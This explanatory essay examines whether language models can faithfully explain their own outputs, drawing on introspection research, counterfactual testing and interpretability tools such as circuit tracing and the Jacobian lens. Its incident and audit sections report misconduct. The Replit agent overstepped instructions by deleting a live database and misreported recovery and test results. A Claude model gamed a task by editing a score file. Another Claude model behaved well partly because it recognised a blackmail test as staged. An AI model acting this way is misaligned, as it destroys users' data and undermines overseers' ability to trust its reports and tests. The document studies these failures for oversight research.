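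### Sarkar's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. When the tenant asks for a reason, the software runs the model again, and the model produces its explanation one token at a time, just as it produced the label.
2. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about the earlier run, such as the activations that led to the label.
3. The model can't get at those facts during the second run, so its explanation can't reflect them.

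Sarkar thinks it makes no difference if the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. Asking for both may lead to a better-argued answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produced the answer.

The first step is correct but proves little. "One token at a time" describes how a model outputs text, not what information it uses to choose each token. A model also predicts tokens when it correctly copies "Thursday" from the landlord's message. The second step is reasonable too, since a model that names the right cause by luck gives the tenant no reason to believe its next explanation. The argument therefore depends on the third step. Sarkar says that *if* the model can't access this information, its explanation can't reflect it, and then assumes that the model can't access it.

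### What the model can reach

Within one conversation, the condition doesn't fully hold. Current language models use attention, which lets the calculation for a new token use numbers that the network computed for earlier tokens. If the tenant asks for the reason in the same conversation where the assistant sorted the message, the calculation for each word of the reply can use what the network computed for the sender's address, for "Dear resident" and for the point just before the label.

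So the model can access some information about the earlier process, but it doesn't have to use it. It could also write a good reply from general knowledge of why people ignore mail, and only experiments can show which it does.

Even here, the model has only partial access to how it produced the label. It can't read its own weights as text, and its activations don't record what label it would have given if the message had come from another address. The activations may have clearly represented the address as a no-reply address even if this didn't affect the label.

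In a new conversation, the earlier activations are gone. If the tenant opens a new chat on Friday, the model may receive only the message and its label, the same information any reader would have. The company could restore access by giving the same model Monday's full context, including the hidden instructions. If the company had replaced the model since Monday, the new model would be explaining another model's decision.

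A self-explanation could also be right because training left the model with accurate knowledge of its own habits, much as people can know that they are impatient without remembering a particular occasion. The model would still have this knowledge in a new conversation. Several of the experiments below test for this knowledge, and they provide little evidence about whether a model can look back at one decision.

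### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence in 1977 that people often don't know why they did something. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked why. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work in discussing whether models have special access to their internal states, and calls the results for models mixed.

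Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard a situation described tended to suggest the same reasons as people who had been in it. They concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what makes people act. By the same reasoning, a language model's explanations of its own behavior are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than an outside observer's guesses.

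The comparison with people weakens the claim that a speaker who sometimes invents reasons can never give a true one. But it gives the tenant no reason to trust the assistant, because nobody should rely on a shopper's account of why they chose the stockings either.

### Testing the assistant's answer

A counterfactual test can check a model's explanation of its own action without determining how the model produced that explanation. The tester changes the part of the input mentioned in the explanation and reruns the system.

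Suppose the assistant replies that the wording decided the label, because "Dear resident" made the message look like a circular. The tester restores Monday's full context and runs each version 20 times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Change to the input | Runs in which the label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 |
| A personal greeting and friendlier wording | 1 of 20 |
| The landlord's personal address as sender | 18 of 20 |

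The first row is a control that shows how often the label changes by chance. New wording changed the label no more often than chance, so the assistant's explanation fails this test. The sender's address had a large effect, so the tenant should ask the landlord to write from another account.

Twenty runs give only rough figures. Based on 95 per cent confidence intervals, the true rate could be as high as about 25 per cent for the new wording and as low as about 68 per cent for the new address. The test therefore can't rule out some influence from the wording, but it does show that the address mattered far more.

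The tester can also check whether the assistant's explanation drew on information about its own decision that an outsider wouldn't have, by giving another model the message and the label and prompting it for the reason. If that model also cites "Dear resident", an outsider could have guessed the assistant's explanation. The explanation would deserve more credit if the assistant had correctly named the address while other models kept citing the greeting.

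### What would have changed the answer?

Instead of rerunning a model with changed inputs, a user might hope to ask it which change would have led to a different answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this question in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case consisted of only two to four facts, such as age and level of education, so each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases. The researchers could therefore test each model on every case and map exactly where its answer changed.

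They then asked the model to change a case so that it would have given the opposite answer. They tested the changed case in a new conversation because a model that can see its earlier answer may be influenced by it.

Without further instructions, the models almost always proposed a change that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To bring a house's value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the most extreme house available in 46 per cent of cases: five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That house would have changed o3's answer, but a seller couldn't tell from the proposal how small a change would have been enough.

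When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average share of proposals that changed the answer fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the smallest effective change in more than 32 per cent of cases on any task.

When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed proposals still failed under every wording. This suggests that most of the failures were not caused by answers that shift with the phrasing, which would leave the model with no stable line to report. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which discussed the line as if it belonged to another model and never considered what its own answer would be. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from about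 21 to 23 per cent.

The experiment had no outside observer making the same proposals, so it can't show whether the models were better or worse than others at predicting their own decisions. All seven models also have newer successors. But a bank that wants to follow the Court of Justice's suggestion and tell applicants which change would have altered the result should find that change by rerunning its system rather than asking the model.

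### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. A person can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on outward signs.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process in a language model as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Comşa and Shanahan had proposed a looser definition, which requires only that a model's report of its internal state be accurate and partly caused by that state. Song and colleagues object that someone who reads their temperature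 off a thermometer would then count as introspecting.

Their experiment also concerns temperature, here meaning the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens. Two GPT models and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", and when told to write a factual one, they nearly always answered "low", regardless of the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from reading the same sentences, and neither did better than chance.

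This was a hard test because the software applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible tokens, so no activation records the setting. At best, a model could infer the setting by detecting that the software had picked tokens the model had scored as unlikely.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested models on something the network does compute, the probability of a sentence or word. They asked 21 open-weight models which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words better continued a text. They then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences and words.

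A model's replies may match its own probabilities because similar models behave alike, and every model is most similar to itself. The researchers therefore included near-twins, models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should have matched them better than they matched its twin's, but they did not. The replies showed no more knowledge of the model's probabilities than an outsider could have gained by studying a similar model. On the grammar questions, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

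Binder, Chua and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict features of their own answers to imaginary prompts, such as the second character of the answer. Each model then predicted its own answers better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on the same facts about the first. Song, Mahowald and Hu reply that the two models differed in many other ways, and that the comparison needed a second model nearly identical to the first. They also note that Binder's models showed the ability clearly only after training, whereas their own 21 models had no such training, so the two findings don't strictly conflict.

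Passing the test in *Looking Inward* also doesn't show that a model knows the reasons for its answers. The model could work out its answer and read off the second character without knowing why it would give that answer.

### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reasons more directly by giving models preferences that the researchers knew. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes $o_i$, such as floor area or ceiling height, and each character had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always preferred the option with the higher total:

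$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

The models saw 50 choices for each character but not the weights behind them. Common sense could not help in guessing the weights, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

After training, each model made thousands of new choices, which the researchers used to calculate how heavily it now weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each one. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The same models without the training could only guess, and their guesses correlated at 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models therefore clearly did better than an outsider who knew only the question. The experiment didn't compare them with an outsider who had also seen the choices and could have estimated the weights by the researchers' own method.

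Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct reports for half of the characters. Their accuracy on the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The training also improved the models' reports about choices for new characters, which relied on preferences the models already had. Accuracy on these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This result is encouraging for developers, but the models could have guessed these preferences using common sense, which is a better guide to ordinary preferences than to random ones. The study did not test whether another model could guess them.

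This is the best evidence here that a model can give a numerical report of what drives its choices that someone can check. It doesn't show that the models introspected. The researchers say that training a model to prefer low ceilings may also train it to describe itself as preferring them. The reports also concern general preferences. In the tenant's case, an accurate report of this kind would be "this assistant usually gives little weight to no-reply addresses", which might not explain what happened on Monday.

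Li, Guo and colleagues came closer to explaining individual outputs in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They used existing interpretability methods to establish facts about a model's workings, including how much particular words in the input had influenced an output, and trained models to state those facts. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But the training can only be as good as the methods that supplied the correct answers, and a developer who can already run those methods on the landlord's message may not need the model's account.

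### Planted thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have access to their current activations. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best settings, and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. A reader could not have guessed the concept from the conversation's text.

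Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the tenant's question. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called it an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations for the earlier text, the model more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, which Sarkar's third step rules out, even though the reason it gave was false.

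Later work has limited what can be concluded from such detection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues summarise two objections in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). Hahami and colleagues found that planting a pattern can make a model more likely to answer yes, which makes questions such as "do you notice anything?" unreliable tests. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

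Rubin and colleagues therefore used a question with nine possible answers. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open-weight model, nine short sentences to read and disturbed its activations for one of them, leaving the words unchanged. When asked which sentence this was, the model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing.

A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, so a model can report where the disturbance was without any broad ability to inspect its own workings. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple program that reads the model's activations at one point, and it found the right sentence 99.1 per cent of the time. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers introduced the disturbance at the seventh layer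 instead of the first, the model's own accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

The model did better than anyone who had only the text, but no better than an outsider who had its activations and a simple tool. Rubin and colleagues also caution that artificial disturbances in lists of short sentences are unlike ordinary use. Nobody inserts a pattern into the activations of the tenant's assistant, and the address and the greeting leave much weaker traces than a pattern four times as strong as the model's normal activations.

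### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result than the 2025 study of proposed changes, which Mayne led. It argues that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If the assistant truthfully says it hid a notice because it came from a no-reply address, a reader should expect it to hide the next notice from that address too. Checking such predictions doesn't require misleading the model, so it avoids a weakness of the hint test, which works less well as models get harder to mislead.

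The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The questions included whether a patient had diabetes and whether an employee would soon resign. Five other models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

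$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. The explanation then raises accuracy by 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11 and 36.5 per cent. Randomness in the models' answers makes a perfect score impossible, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For one Qwen model, the gain was 35.6 per cent out of a possible 78 per cent or so. Gains also varied by subject, from 43 per cent for diabetes to 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

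The explanations misled all five predictors at once in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest models and 6 to 9 per cent for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight ahead and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

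To find out whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain from each kind of explanation:

| Model family | Its own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
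| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped more than those from other families' models, but the latter still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible account of why *any* model might give that answer. Mayne and colleagues believe the remaining advantage comes from self-knowledge, and it might. They point out that it also appears in Gemma 3, which writes no separate chain of thought to consult. But they compared models from different families, so Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection to *Looking Inward* applies here too. A very similar model might have explained the answers just as well.

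The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some of the evidence is about explanations that could have shaped the answer rather than reasons given afterwards.

In practice, people rather than models use these explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar two-stage test with both human participants and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Being able to predict an assistant's behavior helps someone decide whether to leave it in charge of the inbox. But when a message has already gone astray, the tenant can't tell from an average gain of a third whether the explanation for that message is a good one.

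### The deleted database at Replit

The company Replit makes a coding agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for people in the business software industry, spent several days building an application with it and posted about the experience online. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

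When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run the command without permission after seeing empty results from the database and "panicking". It also told him that rolling the system back to an earlier state would not recover the data, but he tried it and it worked. He reported other misleading behaviour in the same project, including a database full of invented people and false accounts of test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company said it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

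Each of the agent's claims needs a separate check. A record of its commands could confirm that it deleted the database. Lemkin tried the recovery and found that the agent's claim about it was false. Only the claim about panic gives a reason, and it is the hardest to check. After a mistake like this, people often write that they panicked, so an outsider who knew nothing about the agent's workings could have produced the same sentence. To test the claim, Replit could have restored a copy of the project to the moment before the deletion and rerun the agent many times, with and without the empty results. Neither Lemkin nor Replit published such a test.

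The agent may have written a plausible sentence about a backup system it knew nothing about. Many reports said that it had lied, but that would require it to have had the correct information and concealed it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists two kinds of misleading account among the difficulties of supervising agents: reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove the agent's actions, and reports that conceal failures.

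The false statement about recovery could have harmed Lemkin more than the doubtful one about panic, because if he had believed it, he would have given up the data. The product could have shown him the available backups directly from Replit's own systems, without relying on the agent.

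## Can interpretability tools supply the explanation?

Lemkin could only read what the Replit agent wrote. Whoever runs a language model can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an output. If researchers could interpret those numbers reliably, they wouldn't need to ask the assistant why it hid the landlord's message.

Unlike the features in Priority Inbox, the numbers don't come with names, so researchers first have to find parts that a person can name and then show that those parts affected the output.

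### Scoring the words in the prompt

Input attribution requires the least knowledge of how the network works. It scores each part of a prompt by its influence on a given output. One technique removes a few words at a time and records how far the probability of the output falls. Another calculates how much the probability would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Programs often display the scores as a saliency map, which colours the most influential words most strongly.

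Suppose the assistant gives the label "unimportant" a probability of 90 per cent. The probability falls to 84 per cent without the greeting and to 35 per cent without the sender's address, so the greeting scores 6 points and the address 55. A tester can check such rankings by removing the top-scoring words from many messages and comparing the effect with that of removing random words.

Not every saliency map would meet the requirement to explain a system's actions. Pafla and colleagues cite research in which saliency scores shifted after changes that made no practical difference, and did not reliably follow the causes of the output. In a 2018 experiment on image classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

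Even an accurate score doesn't show how the model used a word. The model might have used the sender's address as evidence of an automated notice or of advertising, and the map would look the same in both cases.

### Splitting activations into features

To find out how a model used the address, researchers have to look at the steps between input and output. Single neurons are a poor guide because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

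A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes in the activations $x$ from one point in the model, converts them into a much longer list of features $f$, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Researchers train the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to keep the following quantity small:

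$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. If the method works, each active feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

The features come without names, so researchers name each one by collecting passages of text on which it is active and looking for what the passages have in common. They can check a name by testing it on new passages, or by changing the feature and watching the output. They can check a set of features by measuring the reconstruction error.

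The features may not match the concepts people care about. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. They also describe a related fault, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one and leaves something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The tenant's assistant might likewise have no feature for circulars in general, only separate ones for building notices, newsletters and reminders.

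### Linking features into a graph of causes

A list of active features shows what a model represents at some point, but not what that led to. Ameisen and colleagues developed circuit tracing to link the features together. It takes one prompt and one token of the output, and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to that token. The procedure has six steps:

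1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what parts of the network compute from their input, so researchers can follow an influence through those parts. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those parts. The result is a replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The two now give identical outputs on this prompt.
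4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the least influential features, then label the rest and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. The contributions to $t$ add up to a total that decides how active it becomes. This is close to the sum that Priority Inbox used, and makes the same kind of subtraction possible, though the weights hold for only one prompt.

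### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95.

The graph shows two main parallel routes to the answer, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that particular pair, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and favours sums ending in 5. Neither route is enough to fix the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

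Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made the model switch to the method it described.

They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its way of doing arithmetic during training without examples of that method to copy. The reply is a good justification, because anyone can use it to check that the answer is 95, but it appears to be wrong about how the model got that answer. A faithful explanation would be just as short, such as "The sum is roughly 92, and 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5."

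### What the interventions add

So far, the evidence is a graph of the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set each group to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger disturbance than switching it off:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
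| Second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The rough-size route weakens and the last-digit route is unaffected |
| The pair 6 and 9 | The model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers |

The first result fits the graph very well. Suppressing the 6 left the rough size the same and changed the last digit to 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The experiments are good evidence for two separate routes and weaker evidence that each label describes its features precisely.

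The feature for 6 and 9 is also, unexpectedly, active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to work out the year of publication, and because the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, the sum is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. A person who had labelled the feature from sums alone could have predicted this change.

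An intervention of this kind is a counterfactual test inside the model. It is needed because observation alone can't distinguish a feature that affects the answer from one that is active alongside the real cause. In another experiment, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, though neither the prompt nor the answer named the state. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which would be very hard to explain if the Texas features had not affected the original answer.

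These tests can show that a route contributed to the answer, but not that it was the only one. The model could still carry some digits in the part of the computation that the graph leaves out.

### Cases closer to what a user would ask

Few people need to know how a chatbot adds, but Lindsey and colleagues also studied a medical question. They told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain below the ribs and mildly raised liver enzymes, then asked it to name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

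A doctor could use an explanation like that, because it includes an intermediate conclusion, ranks the facts behind it, and has passed a test. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and they found that in other medical examples the model combined sensible steps with cruder shortcuts. In the case of a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, they could not tell from the graph why the model had asked about chest pain.

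Tracing can also show whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. In an Anthropic example, a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate. The model wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate results that would lead to it. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model's internal features matched its written steps.

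### Why no product can do this yet

Lindsey and colleagues found the tracing satisfying for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Pafla and colleagues give the figure as 35 per cent, but the lower figure comes from the researchers who did the tracing. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A bank that has to give every rejected applicant a reason can't use a method that fails on about three-quarters of prompts.

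One problem is that the replacement model does not fully reproduce the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. In a smaller test model, the replacement without corrections chose the same next token as the original for half the prompts, excluding the easiest ones. Corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them, so they explain nothing. When someone asked Claude for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but the graph could not show why because almost everything it contained for the scrambled words was a correction.

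The graphs also leave the attention patterns unexplained, so they show which information reached the answer but not why the model selected it. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options. The model chose B, 1945, and the graph traced this to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The tenant's assistant has to pick out what matters from instructions, preferences and a long thread of messages, so a graph of its label could easily have the same gap.

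Questions about why something did *not* happen are even harder to answer, because the graphs normally include only active features. In the same model, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain an invented answer, researchers have to know that these features should have been active. If the tenant asks why the assistant didn't mark the message as important, the reason may also be an inactive feature, which would have to be found among millions of other inactive ones.

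Interpreting the graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot a graph's key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Each graph covers one token, and according to Anthropic, these times are for prompts of only tens of words. If an assistant sorted 100 messages a day for one user and the graph for each label took an hour and a half to read, explaining a day's labels would take 150 hours. Real conversations and written reasoning run to thousands of words, and an agent may make dozens of decisions in a single task.

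Most people who build products can't trace circuits, because the companies that run closed models send their customers text and not activations. An email company that rents such a model could still score words by removing them and rerunning the model. Anthropic (2025) released its tracing tools for open-weight models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions of the work. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic to repeat the addition experiment on Claude itself.

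### Reading out single words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that avoids much of the labour. It takes the activations at one layer for one token and returns a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text.

To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ alters the activations in the last layer, both for the current token $t$ and for later tokens $t'$. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

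$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ estimates their average effect on the last layer, and the model's own final step converts this estimate into a score for every token. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Once the researchers have computed $J_\ell$, reading a new prompt takes a short calculation instead of hours.

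Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in the lens before it answered 8. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. In four prompts about France, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency to China's, so several calculations used the same representation.

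Anthropic compares these patterns to the small part of human mental activity that people can put into words. This comparison is open to dispute, but the practical result does not depend on it. Researchers can read some of the concepts a model uses while working out an answer as words, and can test these readings by replacing the concepts.

The lens has limits that matter for explanations. It works only for concepts that fit in a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it can read account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of the model's work does not depend on them. When these patterns were removed, the model could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well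 as before.

Sorting email is more like classifying sentiment than answering a riddle about spiders, so the assistant might label a routine message without the lens showing anything useful. If the lens did show "automated" or "generic", the tenant still wouldn't know whether that was the reason for the label until someone suppressed the pattern and checked whether the label changed.

### Decoders that write sentences

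Single words leave much for the reader to interpret, so researchers have also trained language models to turn activations into sentences. Such a decoder takes another model's activations and a question, such as "What does the model take this message to be?", and writes an answer. Training it requires cases with known answers. For example, researchers can give a model an instruction, record its activations while it processes later text, and train the decoder to state the instruction without seeing it. Karvonen and colleagues reported in December 2025 that such decoders could recover facts that a model had learned in further training and that were not in the prompt.

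Of these tools, a decoder gives the output that looks most like an answer to the tenant's question. This is risky because the decoder is itself a language model and can fill in something likely when the activations are unclear. Activations also carry much of the original text, so the decoder may infer from that text what anyone could have guessed. Its answers therefore need to be compared with an outsider's, as self-explanations do.

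A decoder's error rate on one kind of question is weak evidence of its error rate on another, and even a low error rate can mislead. Suppose a decoder is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a model took a message for an advertisement, whichever answer is correct. If the model took 10 out of 100 messages for advertisements, the decoder will answer yes correctly for 9 of those and wrongly for 9 of the other 90, so half of its yes answers will be false. Even a correct answer would show only what the model represented, not that this representation led to the label.

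### What developers use the tools for

Developers mainly use these methods to look for misconduct. Anthropic applied the lens to a scenario from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to improve a system's performance score, but instead it edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model wrote the false values.

Another experiment used an invented situation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had depended at least partly on representing the situation as staged, and its answers would not have revealed this. Anthropic had already described similar experiments in the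 model's system card, the safety report it published with the release in September 2025.

Live products use activations in a simpler way. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that their work had helped put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Each probe checks the activations for one thing, here signs of misuse. The team found that moving from short inputs to long ones was particularly difficult for such probes.

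A probe can run on every message because it checks for one fixed property and produces no explanation. Errors also do less harm in auditing than in explaining. If the lens shows a suspicious word, a developer can spend a day finding out whether it means anything, but a customer who receives a wrong reason can't check it and will probably act on it.

### Who supplies the concepts?

Pafla and colleagues doubt that such tools find the model's own concepts. To make a vast network intelligible, researchers have to divide it into named objects, and these abstractions are "often supplied by the explainer". People may therefore impose their own categories on a system and then report them as discoveries about it. Pafla and colleagues give the example of circuit tracing, where researchers assemble groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that could replace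 human judgement.

The labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, based on examples of text. They could correct the label because it concerned arithmetic, so they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A label that concerns letters from landlords can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible letter. The word "manipulation" in the audit may also be wrong. Anthropic takes it as a sign of what the model was doing, but people also use "data manipulation" to mean routine editing.

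People do choose the labels, but the best reply to this objection is that interventions can test them, because researchers don't decide how the model responds. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. If "Texas" had been only a researcher's idea, there would be no reason for substituting the California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to make the model answer "Sacramento".

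Some of the reply's limits come from how the experiments work. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried their interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success easier. Some effects on other features follow automatically from the set-up, so only changes in the model's output provide a strong test. When they compared the replacement model with the original, the effects of an intervention were similar one layer later but diverged considerably in later layers.

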